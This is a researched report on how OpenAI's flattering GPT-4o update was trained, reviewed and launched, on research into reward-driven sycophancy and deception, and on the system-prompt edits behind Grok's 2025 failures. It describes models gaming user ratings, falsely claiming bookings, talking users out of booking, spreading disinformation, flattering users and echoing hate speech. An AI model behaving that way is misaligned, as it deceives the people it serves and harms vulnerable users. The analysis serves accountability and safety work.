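Williams and colleagues also tried to fix the problem, with little success. Mixing in safety data had little effect, even when it made up 75% of the training data. Using another model to filter out harmful conversations stopped the false claims about bookings, but the trained model then learned to talk users out of booking at all. They deliberately simulated users who reward harm with good ratings, so the experiment cannot show how common such ratings are among real people. They did not test real users, partly for ethical reasons.

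Their explanation of why user ratings are riskier than paid ratings is relevant to OpenAI's remark about memory. A model usually has no information about the paid rater who will score its answer, so it can only learn tricks that work on raters in general. Users reveal a good deal about themselves in conversation, and a memory feature can preserve it, so the model can learn what pleases a particular kind of person.

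More recent work shows similar effects when the reward is success in a competition. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two open models to write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. A simulated audience of 20 people chose between two versions of each text, and training reinforced the one that the majority preferred. The trained models usually beat the originals, with win rates up to 7.5 percentage points above an even split, and harmful content increased in nine out of ten cases. The share of one model's posts that contained disinformation rose from 1.66% to 4.79%, despite instructions to be truthful.

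The results were uneven, though. With the same training method, disinformation in the other model's posts fell from 7.78% to 5.53%. El and Zou's headline figures pair a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the gain comes from one training method and the rise from another. The rise is also small in absolute terms, from 2.28% to 2.60% of pitches. One result carried over to real people, who preferred the trained model's pitch in 56.2% of 925 comparisons.

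Shapira and colleagues tested their theory on prompts that combined a factual question with a user's mistaken belief. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it. Publicly available reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on roughly 30 to 40% of the prompts. The researchers then had a model write several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward. Choosing from more answers made the result more sycophantic on the prompts where the reward favored agreement, and less sycophantic on the others.

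They also suggest that rewards will be more sycophantic when the same person writes the prompt and rates the answer, because people tend to favor answers that match their own mistakes. They have not tested this. If it is right, thumbs ratings are a particularly bad case, since the rater is always the person who asked the question.

### Evidence that the flattery starts earlier

*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) disputes the usual focus on human ratings. The researchers studied three families of open models, SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, whose developers publish a copy of the model after each stage of training. They measured sycophancy in every copy with three existing tests, which check whether a model gives up a correct answer under pressure, agrees with a user's opinions, and protects a user's self-image.

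Most of the sycophancy was there before the models trained on preference data. After supervised training on example answers, each model already had at least 92% of the sycophancy score it would have after preference training. Preference training increased sycophancy in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. The example answers also outnumbered the preference data by 7 to 43 times. In OLMo 3, the largest increase in agreement with users' opinions, 11.7 points, came from a final stage of reinforcement learning that rewards verifiably correct answers, which has no obvious connection with pleasing people.

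This does not refute OpenAI's diagnosis. Yang and colleagues ask where most of a model's sycophancy comes from, while OpenAI was explaining a sudden increase between two versions of the same model. Their models are also much smaller than the ones behind popular chatbots, and their preference data differs from ratings by live users. They acknowledge that leading AI models wrote a sizable part of the example answers, and that those models had themselves had preference training. Some of the flattery in the examples may therefore have come from that earlier preference training.

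Still, their results make it harder to blame the flattery on the thumbs signal alone. The April update also included fresher data, and OpenAI's supervised examples come partly from existing models. If an existing model flatters people, its answers can train the next one to do the same, and whoever selects the examples then shares the responsibility.

### Goblins and the playful personality

OpenAI later found this kind of recycling in its own training. *Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) traces a strange verbal habit to a reward signal that the company had designed for something else. After OpenAI launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and staff began checking for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen the model use "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked them to include those words. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen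 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" had risen 52%. The increases did not seem especially alarming at the time.

The creatures became much more common with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI found that they were concentrated among users who had selected a "Nerdy" personality. That personality produced only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, about 78 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT. The reward signal for the Nerdy style gave higher scores to metaphors with creatures. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked, it tended to score answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins above other answers to the same problem.

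OpenAI had applied the reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present, but the habit of mentioning creatures grew at nearly the same relative rate in answers without them. According to OpenAI, reinforcement learning does not keep a learned behavior within the condition that produced it, and later training can spread the behavior further. Some of the model's answers that mentioned creatures became supervised training examples, which made the next model more likely to mention creatures. Engineers found many such examples in the data for GPT-5.5, which also mentioned raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

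OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward signal and filtered creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, so OpenAI added an instruction against mentioning goblins to its coding tool, Codex.

The goblin habit was harmless and took months to become obvious, while the flattery appeared within days. OpenAI's diagnosis of the goblin habit is much better supported than its diagnosis of the flattery. In 2026 it named the signal, measured its bias on matched answers, and tracked the habit during training with and without the Nerdy instructions. Its explanation of the flattery included no comparable measurements. The goblin case also makes the 2025 diagnosis of the flattery more plausible, because it confirms that a reward signal at OpenAI can change behavior that nobody meant it to affect.

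### Who owns the mixture

OpenAI has not said which teams made the feedback, memory and data changes in the April update, and the same people may have worked on several of them. But the process it describes makes it easy for each group to be responsible for one change while nobody is responsible for how the changes interact. In the invented example, the group that added the thumbs signal and the group that refreshed the primary signal could each correctly say that its change passed.

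Testing every combination is not practical. Ten changes have 45 possible pairs and 1,024 possible combinations, and each would need its own trained model. A company could instead retrain the merged model ten times, leaving out a different change each time. That would find the fault in the example, but it would not settle which group should change its work, because dropping either change brings the candid answer back. One group would want a lower weight on user ratings, and the other would be asked to repair the primary signal. Someone with authority over both groups and responsibility for how the finished model behaves has to choose, or the company may keep whichever change has the better numbers.

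A rule that protects the primary signal's share of the weight would not be enough either, because in the example that signal kept 75% and the flattering answer still won. It would be better to test the merged reward on prepared pairs of candid and flattering answers before training. This is close to what Shapira and colleagues did with their agreeing and correcting answers, and it takes far less compute than training another model. OpenAI made a similar comparison in the goblin case, but only after someone had noticed the goblins. Flattery was easier to anticipate, since OpenAI's staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time before the April update.

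## Approving a release, and why OpenAI launched the flattering model

OpenAI's April update was already too flattering when training finished, but the company could still have caught the flattery before most users did. OpenAI reviews every new version before launch. Some reviewers noticed a problem with this one, but OpenAI launched it anyway because a test with real users had gone well.

### The review in April 2025

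OpenAI has described four kinds of check and what each covers, but it rarely names the teams that run them. Current and former employees interviewed by Hill and Valentino-DeVries identified some of those teams.

| Check | What it measured | Who ran it | Could it stop a launch? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Mathematics, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness | OpenAI has not said | OpenAI has announced no pass mark, but low-scoring versions dropped out |
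| Hands-on review | How the model felt to experienced staff | The Model Behavior team, according to the Times | No, the reviewers could only advise |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly direct harm by malicious users, plus answers about subjects such as suicide and health | OpenAI has not said | Yes, at least for the tests on malicious users |
| A/B test | Thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage | OpenAI has not said, but Nick Turley oversaw the update | It had no formal veto that OpenAI has described, but its result decided the launch |

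The offline evaluations covered behavior, and OpenAI later wrote that those tests "generally looked good". But a personality test can easily miss flattery. If a grader checks whether an answer is warm and encouraging, telling someone that a soggy cereal cafe "has potential" will earn a good score.

OpenAI also tested how its models answered questions about suicide and health, though its wording doesn't make clear whether a bad result could block a launch. According to Tech Policy Press, the complaint by Adam Raine's parents claims that OpenAI evaluated GPT-4o's safety almost entirely on isolated prompts, although people hold long conversations with it. The parents infer this from a document about GPT-5, a later model, so it is only indirect evidence about the April tests. If they are right, the tests would not have shown how the model answered questions about suicide after weeks of agreeing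 with the same person.

In a February 2025 update on its voluntary commitments, OpenAI described the work of several safety teams (OpenAI, 2025). A preparedness team worked on potentially catastrophic risks, research teams worked on the safety and reliability of models, and platform safety teams monitored how models behaved in production. Flattery could fall under "reliability" only on a generous reading. Only the platform teams were explicitly responsible for monitoring model behavior, and they did so after a model was live.

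New frontier models also go through red teaming and checks for severe risks such as cyberattacks. OpenAI expected the April update to be "fairly subtle", so it probably did not treat the update as a frontier model. It did not announce the update in advance.

### A rule without a test

The Model Spec clearly opposed flattery. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) quotes the passage, which tells the model to act as a firm sounding board for users' ideas "rather than a sponge that doles out praise". Under the Spec, the facts in an answer should also stay the same however the user phrases the question.

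Engineers could test that second rule by asking about the cereal cafe once in neutral terms and once as a user who has already signed the lease and is thrilled about it, then counting the drawbacks in each answer. Georgetown Law lists two public sets of test questions for sycophancy, including one that Anthropic developed in 2022. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, some AI experts were astounded that OpenAI had no such test in its process three years later.

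The April model might still have passed an existing sycophancy test. These tests mostly check whether a model changes its position between two answers, and a model can name the same three drawbacks in both while calling the user a visionary in one. OpenAI needed to test tone and praise as well as agreement.

When OpenAI released a revised Spec in February 2025, it published early results on how well its models followed the document across a broad range of scenarios. In May, it wrote that it had extensive tests for areas such as safety and which instructions take priority when they conflict, but was still working on areas they did not cover. Employees told the Times that tests for sycophancy were already in development when the update launched. OpenAI had a rule against sycophancy but did not require these tests to be finished before launch.

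The review also did not cover research on emotional reliance. In 2024, after testers of ChatGPT's new voice mode told it "I'll miss you", OpenAI safety researchers and a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology studied how the chatbot affected its users. They analyzed survey responses from more than 4,000 people and had 981 others use ChatGPT daily for a month. The voice made no difference, but the people who used ChatGPT the most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average.

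This finding does not show that heavy use caused the harm, since lonely or distressed people may use a chatbot more. But it should have affected how OpenAI interpreted the A/B test, which counted frequent return as a success. A version that drew troubled people back every day would score better on that measure than one that helped them enough that they stopped coming back. OpenAI wrote that its work on mirroring (a model's tendency to imitate the user) and emotional reliance was not yet part of the deployment process.

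### How HH won

OpenAI's engineers made many versions of GPT-4o that spring, each with a slightly different recipe for improving science, coding or vaguer qualities such as intuition. The company narrowed these to a handful using tests of intelligence and safety, then gave them to some of its users in A/B tests. Four employees told the Times that the standout was a version that became known internally as HH. Users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back to it daily.

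The Model Behavior team then gave HH its vibe check. A member of the team told the Times that HH felt off because it was too eager to keep a conversation going and validated users in over-the-top language. The Times wrote of the decision that "performance metrics won out over vibes". OpenAI completed the release on Friday, April 25, and chief executive Sam Altman announced on X that the company had improved GPT-4o's intelligence and personality.

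OpenAI's account agrees that it launched the update because the people who tried the model had responded well. The company wrote that the evaluations and the A/B test were positive, so it had to choose whether to withhold the update "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers."

OpenAI lists the A/B test as the last check, while the Times puts the vibe check after it. If the Times is right, the Model Behavior team was reviewing a version that had already beaten its rivals, and objecting meant asking colleagues to give it up. If the team had weighed in before the A/B test, it could have kept a flattering version out of the test.

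Choosing between versions by user preference also favored flattery. Suppose five versions are equally good at coding and differ mainly in how much they praise the user. If users like praise even slightly, a company that picks their favorite will tend to pick the version that praises most. This happens even if no engineer tried to make a flattering version, because choosing this way works like another round of training on approval.

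The A/B test was a poor check on the training because both relied on users' ratings. If those ratings reward the wrong thing, a model trained on them will also do well in the test. OpenAI had added thumbs ratings as a reward signal, then used them in the test meant to reveal mistakes. The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much* (2026), relaying the Wall Street Journal, reports that OpenAI also trained updates to GPT-4o on millions of users' choices between two answers. The A/B test measured side-by-side preferences too.

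### How much weight to give a feeling

It would be unfair to say that OpenAI should have automatically deferred to its testers. Experienced reviewers may dislike something about most new versions, and a team with a veto could hold back improvements in science and coding. No source shows how often the Model Behavior team had objected to earlier updates or how often it had been right.

The company should have asked how much a reviewer's objection raises the chance that an update has a serious fault. In an invented example, 10 of 100 updates have a serious fault in their behavior. Reviewers object to 8 of those 10 and to 27 of the 90 sound updates. An objection is then wrong about three times in four, but it raises the chance of a serious fault from 10% to 8/35, or about 23%.

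Good A/B results should then reassure the company only if faulty updates usually do worse in A/B tests than sound ones. When the suspected fault is flattery, users are likely to rate the faulty version at least as highly as a sound one, so the chance of a fault is still about 23% or more. OpenAI treated users' approval as evidence against the testers' worry, even though a flattering model would be expected to win their approval.

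A 23% chance of a fault would justify delaying an update for several days, though perhaps not abandoning it. In that time, staff could read a few hundred conversations from the A/B test and ask the reviewers to write down what bothers them. That would probably have been enough to find the problem, since users on X identified it in a weekend.

### Whether the testers named the problem

The sources conflict on whether staff raised sycophancy as a concern during testing. OpenAI wrote that "sycophancy wasn't explicitly flagged as part of our internal hands-on testing". It said some testers were more concerned about the change in the model's tone and style, and some had indicated the behavior "felt" slightly off. But three employees told the Times that the Model Behavior team created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy.

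Both statements could be literally true. OpenAI's denial covers only what people flagged "as part of" hands-on testing, and a Slack discussion may not have counted if the reviewers never put the word in a formal assessment. The channel may also have been about GPT-4o in general, since OpenAI concedes that its staff had been discussing the risk for a while. The Times describes the channel just before it describes the launch, which implies that the channel already existed, but the article gives no date.

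Memory could also explain some of the difference. OpenAI published its account a week after the launch. The employees spoke to the Times for an article that appeared in November, after the problem had become widely known as sycophancy, and by then they may have remembered a vague complaint about tone in April as a clear warning. But OpenAI had a reputation to protect, and may have chosen the phrase "not explicitly flagged" carefully.

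The Times makes the more specific claim and has several sources for it, so it seems more likely than not that some Model Behavior staff were calling the problem sycophancy before the launch. It's less clear whether the person who approved the launch knew this. If they heard only that HH "felt off", they had little to weigh against the numbers, but if they heard that it flattered people, they overrode a warning about behavior that violated the Model Spec.

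Later summaries have gone beyond the evidence. The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions* (2025) states that the team "warned against the release" and that management approved it despite the concerns. The Times reports that the team thought HH felt off and that metrics took priority. It does not report that the team asked anyone to stop the launch, or name the person who made the decision.

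### Ten people in ten thousand

Flattery was common, but the A/B test missed it because users liked it. An A/B test can also miss serious harm to a few vulnerable people because such harm is much rarer.

Suppose a new version seriously harms one user in a thousand, perhaps by encouraging a delusion, and the company tests it on 10,000 people. About ten of them would be harmed, and the chance that none would be is 0.999^10,000, or about 1 in 22,000, so the test is large enough to include such cases.

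But the company looks at average approval. Suppose 72% of the other 9,990 people approve of the new version. If all ten harmed people disapprove, overall approval falls from 72.00% to 71.93%. In a sample of this size, chance typically moves the result by about 0.45 percentage points, more than six times as much, so nobody looking at the average would notice the drop.

The people harmed may not disapprove. Someone who believes that a chatbot has revealed the secrets of the universe may give it a thumbs-up and return every day. If all ten do that, overall approval rises to 72.03%, and the ten worst outcomes in the test count as small successes.

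Counting the cases directly would help, but it would not be enough to compare the two versions. The old version may have harmed people too. If it harmed one user in 2,000 and the new version harmed twice as many, two groups of 10,000 would produce about five cases and ten cases, a difference that could easily arise by chance. The company would need about 47,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the doubled rate, using the usual statistical standard. It would also need a way to identify harmed users, and in early 2025 it was not searching conversations for signs of distress.

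These invented rates are in a realistic range. OpenAI later estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania and 0.15% showed potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, which would be 7 and 15 people in a test of 10,000. Those figures come from conversations after the release of GPT-5 in August 2025 and count people who showed signs, whether or not the chatbot contributed. Mental health professionals told the Times that OpenAI might be understating the risk, because studies suggest that 5% to 15% of the population is prone to delusional thinking. In the same test, that would be 500 to 1,500 people who might be especially susceptible to a chatbot that always agrees.

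A problem that looks like noise in a test, with only ten cases, can look like a public health problem after launch. Georgetown Law cites OpenAI's estimate that 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, so a problem affecting one in a thousand users would reach 500,000 people.

Reading a random sample of conversations can easily miss rare harms. If one in 1,000 test users is harmed, a reviewer who reads the conversations of 300 randomly chosen users has about a 26% chance of finding at least one of the harmed people (1 − 0.999^300 ≈ 0.26). To catch rare harms, a company would have to search the whole test for warning signs and have people read the results. This would also have made the common flattery hard to overlook.

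### Persuasion leaves the Preparedness Framework

OpenAI has a stricter procedure for its most dangerous models. Its Preparedness Framework sets out which capabilities the company must test and what safeguards it must have before a launch. An earlier version, labeled a beta, tracked four categories of risk, including persuasion. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), dated April 15, dropped the persuasion category ten days before the company finished releasing HH.

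The new version tracks biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. A second list covers risks that need more study, including nuclear threats and models that deliberately underperform on tests. Persuasion is on neither list. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger thezvi called its removal the one big change he was "definitely not okay with", because he considered the category a strength of the old framework that other companies' frameworks lacked.

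OpenAI's reason was that persuasion did not meet its definition of severe harm, which is the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It also argued that many of the problems need society-wide solutions, such as laws on labeling AI-generated content. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) assigned the remaining work to the Model Spec, to restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and to investigations of misuse such as influence operations. Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a broader social and regulatory issue or folding it into its existing guidelines.

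Most of this work concerns people who use ChatGPT to influence someone else. The framework mentions models influencing their own users only in a promise to keep studying models' "persuasive and relational capabilities", including their effects on emotional well-being. That research had not reached the launch process. The Model Spec forbade flattery, but OpenAI had no deployment test for it.

It would be wrong to blame the launch of HH on this change. The old persuasion category might well have missed the flattery, because a persuasive model changes a person's mind, while a sycophantic one usually strengthens what the person already thinks. HH was also an update to an existing model, and the new framework covers incremental updates only if their capabilities increase unexpectedly and significantly.

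The framework's criteria would also make it hard to add sycophancy as its own category. A tracked risk must be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Sycophancy is plausible and measurable, and its total harm could be severe. If one user in a thousand had a crisis and one crisis in a hundred ended in grave injury, 500 million users would produce 5,000 grave injuries. But these harms build up gradually, and OpenAI can replace the model, so sycophancy would probably fail the last criterion. The criteria suit sudden catastrophes much better than small harms spread across many users.

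Even within the framework, a Safety Advisory Group of OpenAI's leaders only assesses the evidence and makes recommendations. The chief executive, or someone he designates, decides, and can do so without the group's participation. A committee of the board can review the decision, and the board may reverse it. Model Behavior's lack of a veto was therefore not unusual at OpenAI. But the advisory group receives written reports and its reasoning goes on record. OpenAI also may not launch a model with highly dangerous capabilities without adequate safeguards, while no comparable rule backed up a vibe check.

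### Who made, stopped and answered for the change

The engineers who built the candidates and whoever combined the new reward signal with the others made the change. OpenAI has not named any of them. Aidan McLaughlin, one of its model designers, wrote on X that the update had "originally launched with a system message that had unintended behavior effects", as Georgetown Law reports. If the company added or altered that message after the A/B test, users received something the reviewers had not tested, and the people who wrote the message share the responsibility. No source gives the message's date. If the Times is right that HH already felt off in the vibe check, the message alone can't have caused the flattery.

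Several people could in principle have stopped the launch, but nobody with a formal veto was responsible for checking for flattery. The Model Behavior team was responsible for ChatGPT's tone but could only advise. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users, and HH had passed its safety tests. Turley oversaw the update and probably had more influence over its release than any reviewer, at a time when whether users came back each day or week had become an important measure for the product. The Times does not report that he personally rejected Model Behavior's concerns. In July 2025, Georgetown Law listed how the release was approved and who authorized it among its open questions.

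More people publicly answered for the change than were publicly known to have made it. OpenAI published its admission under the company's name. Altman conceded on X that recent updates had made the chatbot "too sycophant-y and annoying". Joanne Jang, the head of Model Behavior, told users on Reddit that the company "didn't bake in enough nuance" when it used their feedback. If the Times account is accurate, her own team had raised concerns about the launch she was explaining.

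This comes close to a pure ownership gap, but whoever approved HH had the power to stop it and knew that some testers had doubts, so the launch was also a bad decision by someone with authority. Still, no rule required that person to weigh the testers' unmeasured impression against the positive numbers, which weakens the argument that OpenAI needed only better judgment and no new structure. OpenAI concluded that its process for reviewing general behavior had been "less robust and formalized" than its process for the safety risks it tracked, and promised to let such concerns block future launches.

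In June 2026, a group of states subpoenaed OpenAI's records on user engagement and sycophancy, according to eWeek's *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing*. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes suits that eight state attorneys general announced that October. The states allege that OpenAI tested its models too little between releases, and they present the sycophancy as evidence that the company was trying to make users dependent. But the evidence about HH fits a less deliberate explanation, in which the company measured approval and trusted the result. Dated Slack messages and the record of the launch decision would show which explanation is right, who approved HH, and whether that person had been told it was sycophantic.

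## Controlling live instructions, and Grok's three prompt failures in 2025

OpenAI's April update went through training, offline evaluations, a vibe check and an A/B test before its full release. An edit to a system prompt can skip all of those steps. xAI traced each of Grok's three failures in 2025 to a change in the model's live instructions, and by its account none involved new training.

### Why a text edit takes effect at once

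Training changes the billions of numbers that make up the model. The system prompt is text that the app sends with each question, so a new version of the prompt can affect the next answer.

Matthew Guzdial, an AI researcher at the University of Alberta, told 404 Media that it isn't easy to quickly make a language model spread one person's ideology. Even correcting a single false claim in a model would take a lot of time and technical work, whereas editing the system prompt is quicker. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* compares prompt editing with Golden Gate Claude, a 2024 demonstration in which Anthropic made a version of its chatbot keep bringing up the Golden Gate Bridge. To do that, Anthropic had to find the parts of the model that represent the bridge and then amplify them.

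Companies often take this shortcut. Platformer reports that Drew Breunig, who reviewed a 17,000-word system prompt for Claude, found many "hotfixes", snippets that address problems discovered after release. One added the fact that Donald Trump is president, which became true after Claude's training data ended.

Neumann, Pi and Singh write in *Who Controls the Conversation?* (2026) that developers rarely report systematic tests of their system prompts and seem to edit them ad hoc. Pre-launch tests may cover the prompt a model launches with, but they can't cover changes made after launch.

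### What change control for a prompt needs

Suppose an engineer responds to complaints that the chatbot praises bad business ideas by adding this line to the system prompt: "Always name the main weakness of any plan the user describes." Good change control would apply four safeguards before that line reached the public.

The engineer needs a reviewer who reads the line and has the authority to reject it. A careful reviewer would ask what happens when a user describes plans for a parent's funeral or for leaving a violent partner.

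The company also needs to test each new prompt, because its effects are hard to predict from its wording. In a test that takes minutes, engineers would ask the model the same questions under the old and new prompts, including many ordinary questions that have nothing to do with business. If the new line spoils 5% of ordinary answers, 60 such questions have about a 95% chance of producing at least one spoiled answer (1 − 0.95^60 ≈ 0.95).

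A log records the exact text, who wrote it, who approved it and when it went live. Without one, staff who see strange answers have to work out what changed before they can undo it. Finally, the company has to restrict access so that nobody can put a prompt live without the reviewer's approval. Otherwise, the review works only as long as everyone chooses to follow it.

### February: an instruction to ignore some sources

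Just before the first failure, users shared screenshots in which Grok said that Musk and Trump deserved the death penalty. *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Igor Babuschkin, an xAI cofounder who led its engineering, called this a "really terrible and bad failure" and said the company had patched it.

Days later, users asked Grok who spread the most misinformation on X and found an instruction in its displayed reasoning to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". Chatbots can invent such instructions, but Babuschkin confirmed on February 23 that this one was real. He said an employee had pushed the change "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation" because they thought it would help. In another post he described the person as a former OpenAI employee who hadn't "fully absorbed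 xAI's culture yet". He also said that Musk was not involved and that xAI reversed the change as soon as users pointed it out.

Users regularly tried to get Grok to criticize Musk. The Independent said it was unclear whether the employee wanted to stop them, though that would be a natural guess, since the instruction did stop them.

Babuschkin argued that "the system is working as it should" because xAI let users see the prompt and they had caught the problem, but this is a weak defense. He described a change that no one had reviewed, and he mentioned no rule requiring review. A long-serving employee could have done the same. Users can also catch only what they think to look for. They were watching how Grok talked about Musk, but an instruction to ignore complaints about a particular car company might have gone unnoticed for months.

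Reversing the edit did not clearly restore the old answers. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) reports that in tests in April, Grok no longer named Musk and Trump as major sources of disinformation, although xAI said the prompt was unchanged. The Decoder suggests that xAI may have fine-tuned the model (trained it a little further) or adjusted its output some other way. Changes in the posts and web pages that Grok finds could also have contributed. When someone asked xAI to be more open about controls other than the prompt, Babuschkin replied "Good point".

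### May: a review that somebody bypassed

At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on May 14, somebody changed the prompt of the Grok bot that replies to people on X. The bot then began to mention, in answers to unrelated questions, "white genocide" in South Africa, a claim that South African courts have rejected. Fortune (2025) reports that one user asked Grok to explain a post by Pope Leo XIV in terms of the video game Fortnite. Grok did so, then discussed attacks on white farmers.

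Jen Golbeck, a professor at the University of Maryland, got the same kind of answer when she tried Grok. She told the Associated Press, in a report Newsday carried, that it didn't matter what people asked. She concluded that someone had hard-coded the response and mistakenly made it come up far more often than intended.

Informed Comment (2025), republishing an article from The Conversation, reports that outside researchers got similar answers by putting one short instruction before their questions, which was to treat the genocide claims as true and cite the chant "Kill the Boer". This supports xAI's statement that a prompt change was responsible, but it doesn't show what wording the person at xAI used. Grok gave the social scientist Zeynep Tufekci a supposed copy of the text, but Platformer warned readers not to trust it.

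If that text was roughly right, the edit may also have affected Grok's answers on other subjects. It reportedly asked Grok to be skeptical of mainstream narratives in general. On May 15, Grok cast doubt on the figure of six million Jews killed in the Holocaust, calling it a number from "mainstream" sources. The Decoder suggested that the two may be connected, and noted that xAI had not said whether they were. A reviewer reading a line about South Africa would probably not expect such an effect, and testing only questions about South Africa would not reveal it.

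xAI called the edit an "unauthorized modification" that broke its internal policies, and said that its existing code review for prompt changes "was circumvented". Its statement leaves out almost everything an outsider would need to judge the failure. VentureBeat points out that xAI gave no names, did not say exactly what the person changed, and did not explain how the change got past approval. heise's *Manipulation of the system prompt* notes that xAI did not explain how an unauthorized person could have such extensive access. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* adds that the company did not say what happened to the staff involved.

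"Circumvented" could mean that the person had emergency permission to skip the review, edited the live system instead of the reviewed file, or approved their own change. Each possibility calls for a different fix, such as granting fewer emergency permissions in the first case or banning self-approval in the last.

It is also unclear whether the review process existed in February. If it did, the employee Babuschkin blamed had ignored it too, and xAI had three months' warning that people could do so. If xAI introduced it later, it failed within three months.

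Platformer observed that Musk, who is from South Africa, often shares similar claims about white people there. That is not evidence that he made or ordered the edit, but xAI did not say who made it, so people were left to guess.

A test run would easily have caught this fault, because it appeared on almost any topic. Ten questions about baseball and television would probably have been enough. But whoever made the edit had bypassed the process that would have included a test.

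### July: several changes in a few days

The July failure is harder to explain because xAI changed several things at about the same time.

| Date in 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|
| June 21 | Musk asks X users for "politically incorrect" facts to train Grok on |
| July 4 | Musk announces that xAI has improved Grok "significantly" |
| July 4 weekend | xAI adds lines on media bias and "politically incorrect" claims to Grok's public prompt |
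| July 7, about 11 p.m. Pacific | A code update adds old instructions to the text that the X bot reads |
| July 8 | Grok praises Hitler, and xAI disables its replies |
| July 9 | xAI deletes the "politically incorrect" line from a public prompt; Musk presents Grok 4 |
| July 12 | xAI explains the failure and adds a similar line back |
| July 15 | xAI edits the prompts again to change how Grok 4 answers |

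Neumann and colleagues traced the dates of the deletion and the new line in xAI's public GitHub record of the prompt for a function called Ask Grok. The Decoder instead dates the return of a "politically incorrect" permission to July 15. The two accounts may refer to different files. xAI, whose GitHub page is now named SpaceXAI, describes the repository as containing prompts for both the chat assistant and the X bot.

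On July 8, an X account named Cindy Steinberg, apparently set up to provoke people, called children who had died in a Texas flood "future fascists". *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) reports that Grok then wrote that people with surnames like Steinberg kept turning up in left-wing activism. When a user asked which historical figure could best deal with the problem, Grok named Hitler and went on to recommend measures like those of the Holocaust. It also accepted the name "MechaHitler", which belongs to a video game villain.

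xAI explained this on its own account. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes the statement, which blames an update to an "upstream code path", meaning software that prepares what the model reads before it answers. The update had added a set of deprecated (retired) instructions to the X bot's input. It was live for 16 hours.

There are three candidates for the cause. They are the new lines in the public prompt, the retired instructions, and the model itself.

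### Testing the public prompt

Over the holiday weekend, xAI had told Grok to "assume subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased" and not to avoid politically incorrect claims that were well substantiated. Alex Mahadevan of the Poynter Institute, a journalism school that owns PolitiFact, told Czopek that a single sentence can fundamentally change a chatbot's answers. He thinks a company that encourages political incorrectness will get a lot of it.

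Users had noticed a change in Grok before its worst posts. *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reported their complaints on the morning of July 8, hours before xAI switched the bot off.

The New York Times tested how such edits changed Grok's answers. According to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*, Times reporters used the API to ask Grok 41 political questions from NORC, a research organization at the University of Chicago, under different system prompts from xAI's past. Any change in the answers came from the prompt, as long as the model behind the API stayed the same. When asked whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016, Grok declined to say under the May 16 prompt, but under the July 6 prompt it answered that the left was associated with more violent incidents.

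By July 11, xAI's updates had moved Grok's answers to the right on more than half of the questions, mostly those about government and the economy. About a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion (FlowingData, 2025). So editing a prompt can change many of a model's answers, but it is an imprecise way to control them.

This is good evidence that the public prompt could explain a political tilt, but much weaker evidence about the praise of Hitler. The Times asked survey questions, while Grok's worst answers came in X threads that already contained provocation. In *No, Grok, No*, the blogger thezvi wrote on July 9 that he did not believe the "politically incorrect" line alone could have caused them, and that he was very confident adding it to ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini would cause nothing similar. He also quoted a user who had spotted a much larger edit two days earlier,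 which removed warnings to be careful with X posts and web search results. Treating random X posts as reliable would make the bot easier to mislead.

xAI's own conduct also suggests that it did not consider the line a sufficient cause. It deleted the line on July 9, then on July 12 added another saying that Grok's response "can be politically incorrect as long as it is well substantiated". A company that held this permission responsible for the Hitler posts would hardly restore it three days later.

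### Testing the retired instructions

xAI said it had found the responsible wording by running multiple "ablations", which means removing parts of the instructions and checking whether the bad answers disappear. It blamed three lines. They told Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct", that it should understand the tone and context of a post and reflect them, and that it should reply like a human and keep the reply engaging.

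Together, these lines plausibly explain Grok's antisemitic replies. A model that matches a thread's tone will write friendly replies in a thread about gardening and antisemitic ones in a thread started by an antisemitic account, and the three lines include no instruction to stop. xAI said that the lines made Grok reinforce what users had already expressed, including hate speech.

The timing also fits, since the posts that made the news came after the update on the night of July 7. The failure depended on context too, as expected under this mechanism. thezvi noted that Grok had not become a propaganda machine on every subject, and that it still said Trump's cuts had damaged the National Weather Service, for example.

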